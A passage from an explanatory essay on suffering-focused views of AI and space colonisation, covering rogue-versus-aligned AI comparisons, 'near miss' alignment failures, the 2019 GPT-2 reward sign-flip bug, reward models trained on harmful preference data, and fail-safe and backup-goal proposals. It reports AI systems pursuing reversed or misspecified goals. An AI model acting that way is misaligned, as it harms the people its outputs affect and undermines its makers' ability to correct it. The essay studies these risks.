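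The inequality also assumes that whoever reaches space first gets all of it. If aliens would take most of it regardless, human settlers would affect only the remainder. The inequality also omits any influence humans might have on the aliens they meet, although Tomasik thinks humans are probably more empathetic than the average civilisation and might persuade others to treat simulated minds better. He says his uncertainty about these parameters is a main reason he is unsure whether colonisation from Earth is good or bad.

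### Controlled AI against rogue AI

If colonisation is going to happen, the remaining choice may be between an AI that people control and one that they don't. Tomasik expected suffering in both cases, and in his essay on AI he tried to compare them using scores he described as made up. The scores were in arbitrary units, with negative numbers for suffering and positive numbers for suffering prevented.

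| Source | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Worker programs and other subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Laboratory experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Extreme projects that people would consider crazy | −10 | none given |
| Wild animals that environmentalists insist on preserving | none given | −0.2 |
| Environmentalists' simulations of nature | none given | −3 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | none given | −100 |
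| Sadists with access to computing power | none given | −15 |
| Discoveries that allow a larger universe or far more computation | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | none given | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

Tomasik gives no totals. Added up, his scores make the human-inspired future about 9 per cent worse.

Human empathy could reduce suffering in some cases. People might insist on something like anaesthesia for simulated subjects, much as they try to reduce the pain of laboratory animals. But fulfilling human goals would also take more than fulfilling an AI's simple goal. A paperclip can last a very long time once made, while a pleasant simulated life needs continual computation. Tomasik suspects that paperclip factories would be monotonous, with a few intelligent supervisors and a great deal of mindless machinery. A future that people enjoyed would contain a lot of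 novelty, and therefore probably many minds.

This explains the −100 for simulations that people value. Tomasik thinks there could be an enormous number of them. He doesn't expect most to contain intense suffering, but he thinks a few might include conscious monsters for players to kill, or insects that spiders eat on the ceiling while simulated people hold a party below.

Small changes to the scores reverse the verdict, and larger ones make it lopsided in either direction:

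| Change | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | −210 | −228.2 |
| Simulations that people value score −80 instead of −100 | −210 | −208.2 |
| People create none of those simulations | −210 | −128.2 |
| The rogue AI wants to minimise something | −60 | −228.2 |
| Leave out new physics and unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | −110 | −208.2 |

Tomasik himself changes the figure for a minimising AI. An AI whose goal was to eliminate cancer, for example, would prefer a smaller universe with less room for cancer, so he would replace the −100 for new physics with perhaps +50. He guesses that minimising AIs are less common than maximising ones but doesn't know by how much.

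The two futures look about equally bad only because of the last row, which scores discoveries that nobody can currently describe. Without that row, the human future looks almost twice as bad as the rogue one. Tomasik said that his analysis had "huge error bars" and that something he had missed might outweigh all of it. The scores are useful as a list of considerations, but they give no reason to prefer either a rogue AI or a controlled one.

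### Near misses

The comparison also leaves out partly aligned AI. Tomasik had noted in the same essay that it might be worse than either fully aligned or completely unaligned AI. He returned to this idea, with two simple examples, in an essay on near misses for his website Reducing Suffering.

In an example Tomasik calls SignFlip, an AI contains a perfect description V of everything humans value, and its makers tell it to maximise V. A cosmic ray strikes the computer and flips a plus to a minus, so the AI maximises −V instead, making the future as bad as possible by human standards in every galaxy it can reach. Tomasik hopes this is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory can deal with cosmic rays, and independent teams can check one another's work. But people do make sign errors, and he recalls getting physics problems in college right except for a minus sign.

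A better description of human values makes the result of SignFlip worse, because it gives the AI more precise information about how to harm people. Tomasik compares this to a typo in a 2016 email. After the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign received a fake security warning, an IT staff member told a colleague that it was "legitimate", having meant to type "illegitimate", and hackers got into the chairman's account. Either a correct reply or an unintelligible one would have prevented this.

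MisconfiguredMinds, his other example, is slightly more realistic. People ask an AI to fill space with as many happy creatures as possible, but its model of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and it creates vast numbers of beings with depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Their suffering would be much less concentrated than in SignFlip because the AI would be causing it by accident rather than aiming for it.

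In both examples, people who spread their values can make the outcome worse by those same values. Someone who persuades the world to care about insects makes it more likely that SignFlip would include tormented ants. In MisconfiguredMinds, the problem is that simulating an animal may take less computing power than simulating a human. A cow has about 3 billion neurons, so if the computing power required depends on the number of neurons, an AI could simulate some 28 cows with the resources needed for one human. An advocate who thinks that a cow matters more than a twenty-eighth as much as a human should therefore consider a universe of miserable cows worse than one of miserable humans.

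Even without AI, concern for animals can lead to harm. Some Buddhists buy captive birds to set them free, and hunters trap birds to supply them, then wait to recapture the birds after their release. If nobody cared about birds, this trade would not exist. Tomasik presumes that concern for animals does more good than harm today, but thinks this might not hold in the most extreme AI cases.

### A curve of risk

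The risk of a near miss is about zero with either no alignment research or perfect research, and highest somewhere in between. With no research, the makers of an AI might end up with something like a paperclip maximizer, whose goals are too far from human ones to count as a near miss, while perfect research would prevent any miss. Tomasik compares this pattern to the Laffer curve in economics, on which a government collects no revenue from a tax rate of zero or 100 per cent.

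In a toy model with invented numbers, getting an AI's goals right takes two steps, first bringing them near human values and then correcting the remaining errors. Each step has the same chance x of success. A near miss occurs when the first step works and the second fails, which has a probability of x(1 − x). If research raises x from 10 to 30 per cent, the risk of a near miss rises from 9 to 21 per cent. If it raises x from 70 to 90 per cent, the risk falls from 21 to 9 per cent. So the same amount of progress can be harmful or helpful, depending on how likely each step already was to succeed.

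Nobody knows where on the curve the risk peaks. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued that the left end, where an AI's goals are unrelated to human ones, hardly matters. Every developer wants an AI to do what the developer wants, he reasoned, and obvious techniques will get its goals roughly right even without help from safety researchers. Further alignment research would then mostly turn near misses into successes. Byrnes said that this applied to the kind of AI he expected and that other designs might produce more random goals. The case for his view has probably grown stronger, since developers now train their leading models on human writing and then on human preferences. But it doesn't follow that the risk has passed its peak, because an AI's goals can be close to human ones and the risk can still rise as they get closer.

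Tomasik also warns that the curve covers only suffering from near misses. An AI that created mentally ill people by mistake might still understand human values well enough to avoid torturing anyone, whereas a paperclip maximizer would have no objection to running painful simulations. Many near misses might also contain fewer minds than a fully aligned future. He has no firm opinion on whether near misses are worse overall, but thinks outcomes close to SignFlip could be terrible enough to make them so, even if very unlikely.

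### The one-in-a-million calculation

SignFlip is most dangerous for people who want to minimise something that is already rare. Tomasik supposes that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could. Specifying a concern for suffering in an AI could at best remove that millionth, but if the sign flips, the AI produces the maximum. Specifying the concern therefore increases expected suffering if the chance of a flip exceeds one in a million. At a chance of one in 100,000, expected suffering would be ten times the default.

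A one in 100,000 chance of a sign flip would hardly matter to someone who instead wants to maximise happiness. If the default future contains a millionth of the happiness that is possible, a flip can lose only that millionth, while success gains nearly all the possible happiness.

The calculation is correct, but its result is sensitive to two figures that nobody has estimated well. If the default future contained a thousandth of the possible suffering, the tolerable flip probability would rise to one in a thousand. If specifying the concern removed only half of the default suffering, the tolerable probability would be halved.

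A more serious problem is that the disaster may not depend on anyone having specified a special concern for suffering. Tomasik himself points out that classical and negative utilitarianism have the same worst outcome, so an AI that maximises happiness minus suffering would be just as terrible after a sign flip. Most people who try to give an AI human values will include some objection to misery. If they do, the danger is already there, and extra weight on suffering may add very little to it. The calculation is then mainly an argument against specifying human values in full, and says little about how much weight suffering should get among them. (Tomasik jokes that SignFlip is perhaps the only good argument for a utilitarianism that counts happiness and ignores suffering. In MisconfiguredMinds, negative utilitarianism is the safest theory, because its followers would not try to fill space with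 happy minds in the first place.)

Tomasik suspects that concern for suffering does a lot of good among people who can research problems like this one, but he is less sure that anyone should try to write it explicitly into an AI.

### The sign error of 2019

A real sign error occurred in an early experiment on training language models with human feedback. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) set out to make a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 continue passages from books in a more positive tone. They showed people four possible continuations at a time and asked which was best. They used these choices to train a reward model, a program that predicts how much people will like a text, and then trained GPT-2 to score well with it.

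A language model that only chases a high score will soon write nonsense that happens to please the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from ordinary language. The full reward was

R = r − β log(π/ρ),

where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the new model gives to a text, ρ is the probability that the original model gives to it, and β sets the size of the penalty.

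While reorganising their code, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Normally this would have produced gibberish, because the model would also have gained by drifting away from ordinary language. But the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty for drifting, so the two flips cancelled and the penalty kept working. In effect, the model maximised −r − β log(π/ρ), and learned to write fluent text that people would rate poorly. The instructions had told people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage was. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested that a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets workers stop a production line, would have allowed the people rating the texts to halt the training.

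This closely resembles SignFlip in one respect, because the system stayed competent while producing what the instructions said to avoid. It also happened at a leading AI company, which might have been expected to catch a sign error.

In other respects the GPT-2 bug was very different from SignFlip. The model had learned which texts get bad ratings, not what people value, and its output was "maximally bad" only on the scale the researchers had set up. Nothing suffered, the problem was obvious from the output, and GPT-2 could not stop its makers from fixing the code.

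OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), also described the bug. A worried reader asked on a forum how likely it was that something similar would lead to a catastrophe worse than extinction. In the discussion, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, one participant estimated a chance of less than one in a million that an AI trained from scratch on a reversed goal would kill everyone before anybody noticed. He had made this mistake many times himself, and the system usually learned nothing. The reader lowered their estimate from about one in 3,000 to about one in 30,000. Another participant still thought the risk deserved more attention, because the error had already happened once and an extra hour of checking the code could have prevented it.

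These guesses fall on both sides of Tomasik's one-in-a-million threshold, so they can't settle his calculation. They also mostly concern whether a reversed AI would escape notice, and creating as much suffering as possible would take much more than that. The participant who gave the most reassuring answer assumed that the AI would start out knowing nothing and would reveal its reversed goal while it was still weak. He thought the bug more dangerous if people inserted a goal into an AI that already understood the world, though he doubted that AI would be built that way. GPT-2 had learned language before the faulty training began, and developers of today's much more capable models also teach them about the world first and adjust their behaviour afterwards.

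More recent work shows that a reversal doesn't require a bug. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes reward models that researchers trained on 1,000 pairs of answers about either medicine or finance, with the harmful answer marked as better. The reward models came to prefer harmful answers to general questions as well. Training on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer one marked as better, did not have this effect. Language models that learned from the same harmful pairs changed much less than the reward models. A broad reversal of preferences is therefore more plausible than it was in 2019, because bad data on a single subject can cause one. But the researchers chose the bad data deliberately, and preferring harmful advice is still far from wanting to cause suffering on a cosmic scale.

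The group's later advice distinguishes near misses from alignment in general. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* lists research into AI designs that reduce the risk of near misses as one of the most robust ways to help. Yudkowsky also considered near misses dangerous enough to propose a safeguard against them.

### Suffering before survival

In a 2016 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, then called FRI, Althaus and Gloor concluded more generally that people who put suffering first should prioritize s-risks over extinction risks. They argued that preventing extinction makes a large future more likely but often does little to improve it. A disaster shelter, for instance, might help humanity survive, but the survivors might rebuild with worse values and a worse arms race than today's.

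Althaus and Gloor argue that preventing extinction is good by a person's values only if she expects the future to contain more happiness per unit of suffering than she thinks is needed to outweigh it. Some prominent effective altruists had told them privately that they expected a million units of happiness for each unit of suffering, a ratio that would satisfy even someone who gave suffering 1,000 times the weight of happiness. Althaus and Gloor agree that the ratio is above one, plausibly well above, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. But they think that expecting a million to one requires far more confidence about the distant future than anyone could have. They add that most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures that contain a vast amount of it, so the future is less likely to be good than the average suggests.

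Althaus and Gloor also argue that people underestimate the risk of astronomical suffering because each way it could happen sounds far-fetched. If there were ten independent routes with a 2 per cent chance each, the chance of at least one of them happening would be 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 per cent. The warning is fair, but optimists can apply the same reasoning to unplanned happiness, as Althaus and Gloor admit in a footnote that mentions "happy subroutines". They reply that anyone who gives suffering extra weight should still expect the bad accidents to matter more than the good ones, and that more arrangements of matter probably amount to strong suffering than to something people would value highly.

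Their practical argument is that avoiding the worst futures may be easier than achieving a utopia, which requires people to get almost everything right. They also expected to find some easy improvements because hardly anyone was working on avoiding the worst futures in 2016.

### Whether people would aim at good futures

William MacAskill has given optimists a better argument than extrapolating from past progress. He argues that people sometimes create good things simply because they are good but rarely create bad things simply because they are bad. A civilisation with a galaxy's resources could therefore devote many of them to making lives as good as possible, while hardly anyone would want to make lives as bad as possible. If deliberate effort produces far more happiness or suffering per unit of resources than accident does, the happiness people create deliberately could outweigh a great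 deal of suffering that they cause through indifference.

Gloor accepts part of this. In 2018 he guessed that an astronomically large paradise, even with some suffering in it, was about 40 times less likely than all the other futures in which space is colonised but there is much less happiness. When a reader later asked about the probabilities, he said that very good futures seemed a lot more likely than very bad ones, because people would try to bring them about, while very bad ones required things to go wrong in specific ways. The two statements are compatible because the first compares paradise with all the less happy futures, including mediocre ones, and the second compares very good futures only with very bad ones.

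This matters most to people who think that happiness can compensate for suffering. For a strict negative utilitarian, good intentions help only if they lead people to prevent suffering. Gloor estimated in 2018 that people should concentrate on avoiding bad futures if they consider preventing extreme suffering more than about 100, or perhaps 1,000, times as important as creating the best possible happiness. He calls their views "downside-focused".

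Others defend survival for its option value, arguing that wiser descendants can decide whether to colonise space and can stay at home if suffering turns out to matter most. Gloor replied that this helps in futures where careful and compassionate people are in control, but most of the worst outcomes are already unlikely in those futures. He expects most future suffering to come from cases where such people never get to decide. He still gives option value some weight, because careful descendants would know more and might discover considerations nobody has thought of yet.

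### Why Gloor favoured aligning AI

In his 2018 analysis, Gloor treated AI separately from other threats to human survival. He thought that a catastrophic pandemic or nuclear war would probably only delay space colonisation, and put the chance that humanity would eventually recover and settle space at about 80 to 93 per cent. Preventing all such catastrophes would make colonisation perhaps 10 to 20 per cent more likely. From a downside-focused point of view, that increase is a disadvantage, and he tentatively thought that it outweighed the benefit of a more stable world. He wasn't confident, because a civilisation that had to rebuild might handle AI worse the second time.

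A rogue superintelligence differs from other extinction risks because it would probably colonise space itself. Preventing it would therefore change who colonises space, rather than whether anything does. An AI that cared about suffering might run fewer or less detailed simulations and accept slightly less efficient robots if they were happier. Tomasik had reached a similar preference in his essay on AI, despite his inconclusive scores. He favoured research on the kind of AI that would colonise space, such as MIRI's, over work to prevent biotechnology or nanotechnology disasters, which might kill everyone but would not lead to space colonisation.

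Gloor would have been more enthusiastic about alignment research if not for the risk of near misses, in which alignment narrowly fails. An AI might faithfully serve cruel people, or its makers might permanently give it a definition of suffering that left out insect-like digital minds. He expected most failed attempts at alignment to turn out no worse than an AI with random goals, but thought a few might be much worse. He concluded that, by downside-focused values, alignment research was roughly neutral or slightly positive if researchers gave little thought to the worst failures, and strongly positive if they took care to avoid them.

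Gloor's judgement of "slightly positive" could easily become slightly negative at a different point on the curve of near-miss risk, and he offered no calculation to rule this out. But his conclusion doesn't require one as long as people can choose which alignment research to support. Work that helps humans notice and correct an AI's mistakes is valuable on either side of the curve's peak, whereas an early attempt to specify human values completely makes SignFlip possible. He also insisted that downside-focused altruists should not increase the risk of extinction, even if their own values seemed to favour an empty universe, and should look for improvements that people with other values would welcome.

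## The case for cooperating with people who want a large future

Tomasik put the chance that space colonisation would increase suffering at about 70 per cent. In the same essay, he nevertheless recommended that "suffering reducers", his name for people who share his priority, let others pursue their dreams of settling space and ask for stronger precautions against suffering in return.

### Why not resist

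Tomasik thought resistance to advanced AI and space travel would probably fail. He guessed that someone would develop them whatever a society decided, and that only extreme measures could prevent it. The people who develop them will eventually hold most of the world's power. They will also be unusually keen on settling space, since people who dislike the idea will not have worked on it. A group that spent decades fighting these developers would probably lose and then depend on their goodwill.

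Tomasik did not consider resistance completely hopeless, but he preferred a decent chance of partial success to a tiny chance of total victory. Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign against colonisation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing all the suffering colonisation would cause, while a friendly approach has a 1 in 10 chance of getting the colonisers to prevent a tenth of it. The campaign prevents 0.1 per cent of the suffering in expectation, and the friendly approach prevents 1 per cent. Tomasik also thought there was a roughly 30 per cent chance that colonisation would reduce suffering, in which case a successful campaign would be a mistake and the friendly approach would still work out well.

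Colonisation would also leave many smaller questions open, such as whether settlers bring wild animals and whether they run simulations of beings that suffer. Tomasik wanted suffering reducers to have a say in these decisions, and he expected colonisation's supporters to take ideas more seriously when they came from friends.

Tomasik also worried that if suffering reducers were hostile to others, they would become "a despised group" and damage their own cause. Nazi atrocities made eugenics more taboo, and critics of technology sometimes get compared to the Unabomber. Most people already want to prevent suffering, so a movement that discredited that goal could easily do more harm than good. The risk was greater than usual for suffering reducers because critics already said that they ought to want the world destroyed.

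Tomasik credits Carl Shulman, who had also asked whether pleasure and pain take equal energy to produce, with encouraging him to discuss cooperation. He resisted Shulman's claim at first, but "eventually realized he was right". Tomasik's later, more theoretical essay on compromise also draws heavily on Shulman's ideas.

### What two opposed groups can gain

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) gives an example of how opponents can both gain from a deal. It imagines a race to build the first general AI, which would let the winner impose its values on the future. On one side are deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild nature with all its suffering. On the other are animal welfarists, who would remove most wild habitats to end that suffering. Each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If both sides value victory at 100 and defeat at 0, the race has an expected value of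 50 for each.

The animal welfarists could instead propose to remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, such as insects that large animals don't depend on. They could keep some members of every species and add lifelike robots or simulations that leave out the pain. If the ecologists consider this about 60 per cent as good as victory, each side is certain to get about 60 per cent of the value of winning.

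The gain in this example comes from each side giving up things it values much less than others, without either becoming more sympathetic to the other side. The gain disappears if the two sides want exactly opposite things, and it can also disappear if one side gets increasing returns from control. Tomasik imagines an agent who values a happy brain in proportion to the square of its size. Half the available matter would give this agent only a quarter of the greatest possible value, while a coin flip for all of it has an expected value of half, so the agent would rather fight. He thinks such agents are rare.

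The goals of people who want a large future are mostly not the exact opposite of those of suffering reducers. Someone who hopes for galaxies full of happy minds loses little if the programs that maintain those galaxies cannot suffer. Trading with such people may get a strict negative utilitarian more humane machinery, though not an empty universe. In Tomasik's example of a compromise, a robotics company's best training method makes its robots suffer. After a long fight over a ban, lawmakers allow the method only where the company can show an ethics committee a clear need for it.

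Toby Ord had proposed a similar deal for charities in 2008. Charities for and against gun control could each cancel some of their spending and give the money to a cause they both support, such as aid to poor countries. Tomasik suggested that suffering reducers and supporters of colonisation could do the same, but he had never heard of an organisation making such a deal. He thought this might be because each side overrates its own effectiveness, or because people make political donations mainly to show which side they are on. Ord is one of negative utilitarianism's main critics, but he shared this part of Tomasik's outlook and later developed the general idea in *Moral trade* (Ord, 2015), published in *Ethics*.

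### Whether the other side would keep its word

Each side in a deal may be tempted to cheat. Game theorists study this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by being selfish whatever the other does, but both do better if neither is selfish than if both are.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014) uses the example of two clubs that promote rival text editors, Emacs and Vi, at the same fair. If a club spends an hour helping to organise the fair, both clubs gain 10 sign-ups. If it spends the hour on its own booth, it alone gains 15. Each club thinks the other's editor is harmful, so it subtracts half a point from its score for every sign-up the other gets. The table gives the Emacs club's score first.

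| | Vi club helps with the fair | Vi club works on its booth |
|---|---|---|
| Emacs club helps with the fair | 10, 10 | −2.5, 20 |
| Emacs club works on its booth | 20, −2.5 | 7.5, 7.5 |

Whatever the Vi club does, the Emacs club gains 10 points by working on its own booth. The same is true for the Vi club, so both end up with 7.5 when they could have had 10. But if the fair takes place every year, each club has to consider how the other will respond next time.

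The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments in which strategies played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. The most successful were "nice", meaning they never defected first, but they did retaliate. Tomasik concluded that suffering reducers should not be the first to work against the colonisers. If the colonisers showed no interest in reducing suffering, suffering reducers should stop cooperating until that changed.

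The comparison is weakest for the race to control the first general AI, where the stakes are highest. Tomasik describes this race as a one-shot dilemma, although the competitors will deal with one another many times before it ends. Suffering reducers would have to hold back now, while the colonisers would keep most of their promises only after they had got what they wanted. If one faction controlled everything by then, nobody could punish it for breaking its word. Tomasik recognised this problem and called for urgent research on how to make such compromises last. The institute later did related research on conflict between AI systems. In the meantime, the safest deals for suffering reducers are those the other side carries out early, for instance by building a precaution into an AI before anyone switches it on.

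### Whether a small group has anything to offer

Tomasik accepted that "might makes right" in these bargains. Each side's share depends roughly on its chance of winning a fight between them, not on fairness, and suffering reducers were a tiny minority.

He used a standard rule from the mathematician John Nash to calculate what a weaker side might get. The rule picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. If the animal welfarists have a 20 per cent chance of winning and the ecologists 80 per cent, it gives them about 34 and 88 points respectively, so the weaker side gains 14 points and the stronger side 8.

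This seems encouraging for small groups, but less so for very small ones. Tomasik assumed that if the animal welfarists get x, the ecologists can get at most 100 − x²/100. By this formula, a side with a 1 per cent chance of winning would go from 1 point to about 6, while its opponent would go from 99 to about 99.6. The weak side would get about six times as much, but the strong side might not consider 0.6 points worth the trouble of negotiating. The formula also assumes that the strong side loses almost nothing by making the first few concessions.

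Tomasik's argument also contains a tension. The most obvious thing suffering reducers can offer is not to oppose colonisation, but if their opposition would fail anyway, the colonisers have little reason to make concessions in return. Tomasik's partial answer is that a small movement may grow. He thought the movement against wild animal suffering was likely enough to grow that he would not settle early for small concessions, and he compared the decision to selling a startup. He acknowledged that holding out can go wrong. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012. But the prospect of growth gives suffering reducers bargaining power only if the colonisers also expect the movement to grow.

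The group could more plausibly offer ideas about how a large future might go wrong and how to prevent that. This is closer to persuasion than to trade, so "bargain" may be too grand a word for what the group could expect. Tomasik thought persuasion was compatible with trade as long as it was honest, because an open-minded person benefits from hearing a good argument. Smear tactics and misleading images only shift power from one side to the other. The colonisers owed the group nothing, but many of them already disliked suffering and might listen to someone who was not trying to stop them.

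### If the other side gives nothing back

In its essay, the Center on Long-Term Risk recommends cooperation but advises going on the offensive if the other side keeps accepting concessions and giving nothing in return. It cites President Barack Obama's attempts to compromise with Republicans as an example of cooperation failing in this way.

By Tomasik's own reasoning, a campaign against space colonisation would probably fail and damage the group's reputation, so threatening one is not very credible. The group might also struggle to tell whether the other side was cooperating, because a company that made its AI more humane might have done so anyway. The essay mentions this problem with concessions in general.

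Tomasik's case against hostility does not depend on reciprocity, because a futile and unpopular campaign is a bad idea even against people who never return a favour. The case for actively helping them does depend on it, since a suffering reducer would have no strategic reason to spend time or money on making colonisation more likely if colonisers never took suffering seriously. Under the group's version of cooperation, colonisers should also work more on making colonisation humane and well governed and less on making sure it happens.

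Cooperation of this kind is largely a tactic. Tomasik wrote that compromise is worthwhile even for someone who does not care "in the slightest" about the other side's goals. A critic could reasonably ask whether such a person would still compromise if she could get her way in secret.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay argues that a suffering-focused altruist should not try to deceive people with other values. One slip could ruin her reputation, and her dishonesty might show without her noticing, so it is better to become someone who really wants to help them. She might also be wrong about ethics, and would probably have held their values if she had had their genes and upbringing. The essay calls this rule "a weak ethical injunction", less strict than the rules against lying and stealing. It no longer applies when others keep doing serious harm and show no remorse.

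Cooperation is a tactic that suffering reducers are supposed to follow as if it were a principle, without recalculating each time. That makes them safer to deal with, but it will not fully reassure someone who thinks wiping out humanity would be wrong whatever the consequences. Most of the reasons for cooperating concern reputation and retaliation, and they would weaken if suffering reducers ever became powerful enough not to need allies.

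### Cooperating with agents one can never meet

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Caspar Oesterheld proposed a reason to cooperate that does not depend on anyone seeing the cooperation or returning the favour. The paper starts from a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter played with his friends. In Oesterheld's version, twenty people receive the same letter and cannot communicate. Anyone who replies "C" gives each of the others $2, and anyone who replies "D" gets $5. Each person gets $5 if they all choose D and 19 × $2 = $38 if they all choose C.

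A player is $5 better off with D whatever the others do. But if she knows that the others think about such problems much as she does, and she chooses C, they have probably chosen C too. Hofstadter called cooperating for this reason "superrationality". It does not require the players to think exactly alike. If her choosing C raises the probability that each of the others chooses it by p, she gains an expected $38p from their choices and loses $5, so C is better if p is greater than about 0.13.

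Whether this reasoning is valid is a major dispute in decision theory. In causal decision theory, only the effects of a choice count. One player's reply cannot affect another's, because the letters are separate, so she should choose D. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out, which is C. Oesterheld does not commit to the evidential theory, since several newer theories also recommend C, but his argument requires rejecting the causal one, which many experts would not do. He cites a survey in which about 30 per cent of philosophers gave the causal theory's answer to Newcomb's problem, the standard test case, and about 20 per cent gave the rival answer. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to side with the causal theory.

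Oesterheld does not think superrationality matters much between people on Earth, because they usually know too much about one another. Once a player has good evidence of what the others will do, she learns little more from her own choice. When Hofstadter ran the game, 14 of his friends defected and 6 cooperated. But the universe is probably far larger than the part we can observe, and may contain enormous numbers of agents who reason about such problems in similar ways. If a person's decision to cooperate raises her estimate of the chance that each of a billion distant agents will cooperate by one percentage point, she can expect ten million more of them to do so.

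Large numbers help only if many of these agents share each set of values. If a billion agents had a billion different goals and each helped one other at random, those ten million extra favours would come to only a hundredth of a favour per goal. With 1,000 sets of values, each held by a million agents, every set would receive about 10,000 extra favours, and its holders would do about 10,000 for others. Cooperation is then worthwhile if a favour benefits those who receive it more than it burdens those who do it.

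A suffering reducer might live in a world with hardly any suffering left. She could use her resources either to reduce suffering by one more unit or to create a happy society that others would value at 100 units. Elsewhere, someone who cares mostly about art might live in a world full of interesting things and neglected misery. Each can do far more for the other's values than for her own. They will never meet, but if they reason alike and both help, each will get more of what she values than if both had pursued only their own goals.

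Several other things must be true for this to work:

- The agents care about what happens in the world, including parts of it they will never see, and not only about their own experiences or conduct.
- They can form a reasonable idea of what the others value, or leave this to descendants who can.
- They are able to help those values, and everyone gains overall when they do.

One objection is that the only agents who reason sufficiently alike may be near-copies, who would share the same values and have nothing to trade. Oesterheld replies that a decision theory is a method for pursuing goals and does not determine what the goals are. He points out that Tomasik and Yudkowsky have very different values but agree that considerations beyond causation matter in decision theory. Their example shows that people with different values can agree on this point, but not that their decisions are closely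 linked.

If Oesterheld is right, pretending to cooperate is pointless, because doing so suggests that similar agents elsewhere are pretending too. Cooperation also does not require the people one helps to return the help, so a suffering reducer can have reason to help space colonisers who reject the theory, provided that cooperators elsewhere share the colonisers' values.

Oesterheld illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. If both players' values are equally common among distant cooperators, a superrational player should add the two scores. Against someone who is certain to defect, cooperating gives a total of 3 and defecting gives 2, so she should cooperate. But in a repeated game this would teach her opponent to exploit her, and Oesterheld thinks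 she might still have to punish defection to some extent.

The theory also limits what suffering reducers should campaign for. If a society's concern for suffering is about average, Oesterheld advises against trying to make its people care more about suffering at the expense of happiness or nature. Similar agents with other priorities would probably push their own societies the opposite way, and the efforts would cancel out.

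Researchers now call the idea "evidential cooperation in large worlds". The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists work on it up to 2025 but says it is not currently one of the group's research priorities.

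## What the institute proposed to do about AI

FRI's earliest practical ideas about AI focused on getting more people to care about suffering, including the suffering of minds very unlike their own, so that whoever controlled powerful AI would do less harm with it. From 2016 its staff also proposed changes to AI systems themselves, and by 2026 their successors at CLR were running experiments on language models.

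For futures in which people keep control of AI, Gloor recommended raising concern for animals and "weird" digital minds, and promoting cooperation between people with different values. He also suggested funding whichever AI safety project had the best values. But spreading values this way can backfire. The Center on Long-Term Risk later warned in its beginner's guide that people with other priorities might respond by campaigning harder for their own, so that the efforts cancel out. A civilisation that valued digital minds might also create many more of them, including some that were miserable.

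### Gloor's fail-safe measures

In June 2016 Gloor admitted that FRI had spent too long asking whether AI safety work as a whole was good or bad for people who want to reduce suffering. He now thought that the category was too broad for the answer to matter much, and that it was more useful to look for particular kinds of safety work that would prevent the worst outcomes. He called some of these "fail-safe" measures, precautions that limit the suffering an AI causes if control over it fails. The central idea came from Tomasik.

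Gloor thought that being confident of a utopia required the right people to build the first superintelligence, know how to give it values, have a satisfactory description of those values, and protect it from errors in its decision-making. If each condition independently had a 50% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be one in sixteen. A fail-safe measure only has to make some of the other fifteen cases less terrible.

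Gloor proposed that alignment researchers start with the mistakes that would cause the worst near misses, because progress in alignment can make a near miss more likely before it makes one less likely. They would compare ways of giving an AI its values by asking what happens when each one fails. For example, programmers could write out a complete goal, or they could tell the AI to work out what people would want after long reflection. Gloor left open which of these was more likely to go badly wrong, and whether it would help to build AI that lets people correct it. Researchers need to know what the worst mistakes are before they can start with them, so he also called for a search for failures that nobody had anticipated.

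Gloor also proposed concentrating on the AI designs whose failures would be worst. His main example was reinforcement learning, which he feared would produce easily satisfied AIs like the "paperclip protector". He suggested work on interrupting such systems safely and on giving them better goals. This work only has to make an AI controllable enough to avoid the worst outcomes. But he worried that it might speed up AI development, especially of designs that are hard to control.

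A third proposal was to give an AI a simpler, less ambitious backup goal that takes over if its main goal fails a safety check. An AI meant to create happy minds might first have to show that a small sample of them really are happy. If they weren't, it would switch to the backup goal. Gloor expected it to be hard to find safety criteria that people with different values could accept, and to make sure that the backup took over in the right circumstances. The check would also have to catch mistakes the designers had missed, but if they had misunderstood happiness when they wrote the main goal, they might easily repeat the misunderstanding in the check.

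Backup goals require developers who already worry about safety. For those who don't, Gloor proposed dummy goals, which researchers would use while testing early systems. A dummy goal should be easy to program and interesting enough to measure progress in general intelligence. It should also lead to a decent outcome if the system unexpectedly became superintelligent during a test. Getting such developers to use one is difficult, since they probably consider that kind of sudden jump very unlikely.

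Gloor presented all this as preliminary and did not name a suitable dummy goal. His worry about AIs with modest goals makes one harder to find, because a good backup or dummy goal would have to limit what the AI does to achieve it, as well as be easy to achieve.

### Threats against something harmless

Another idea from the same period, the surrogate goal, dealt with extortion. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann published it under that name in a 2017 blog post.

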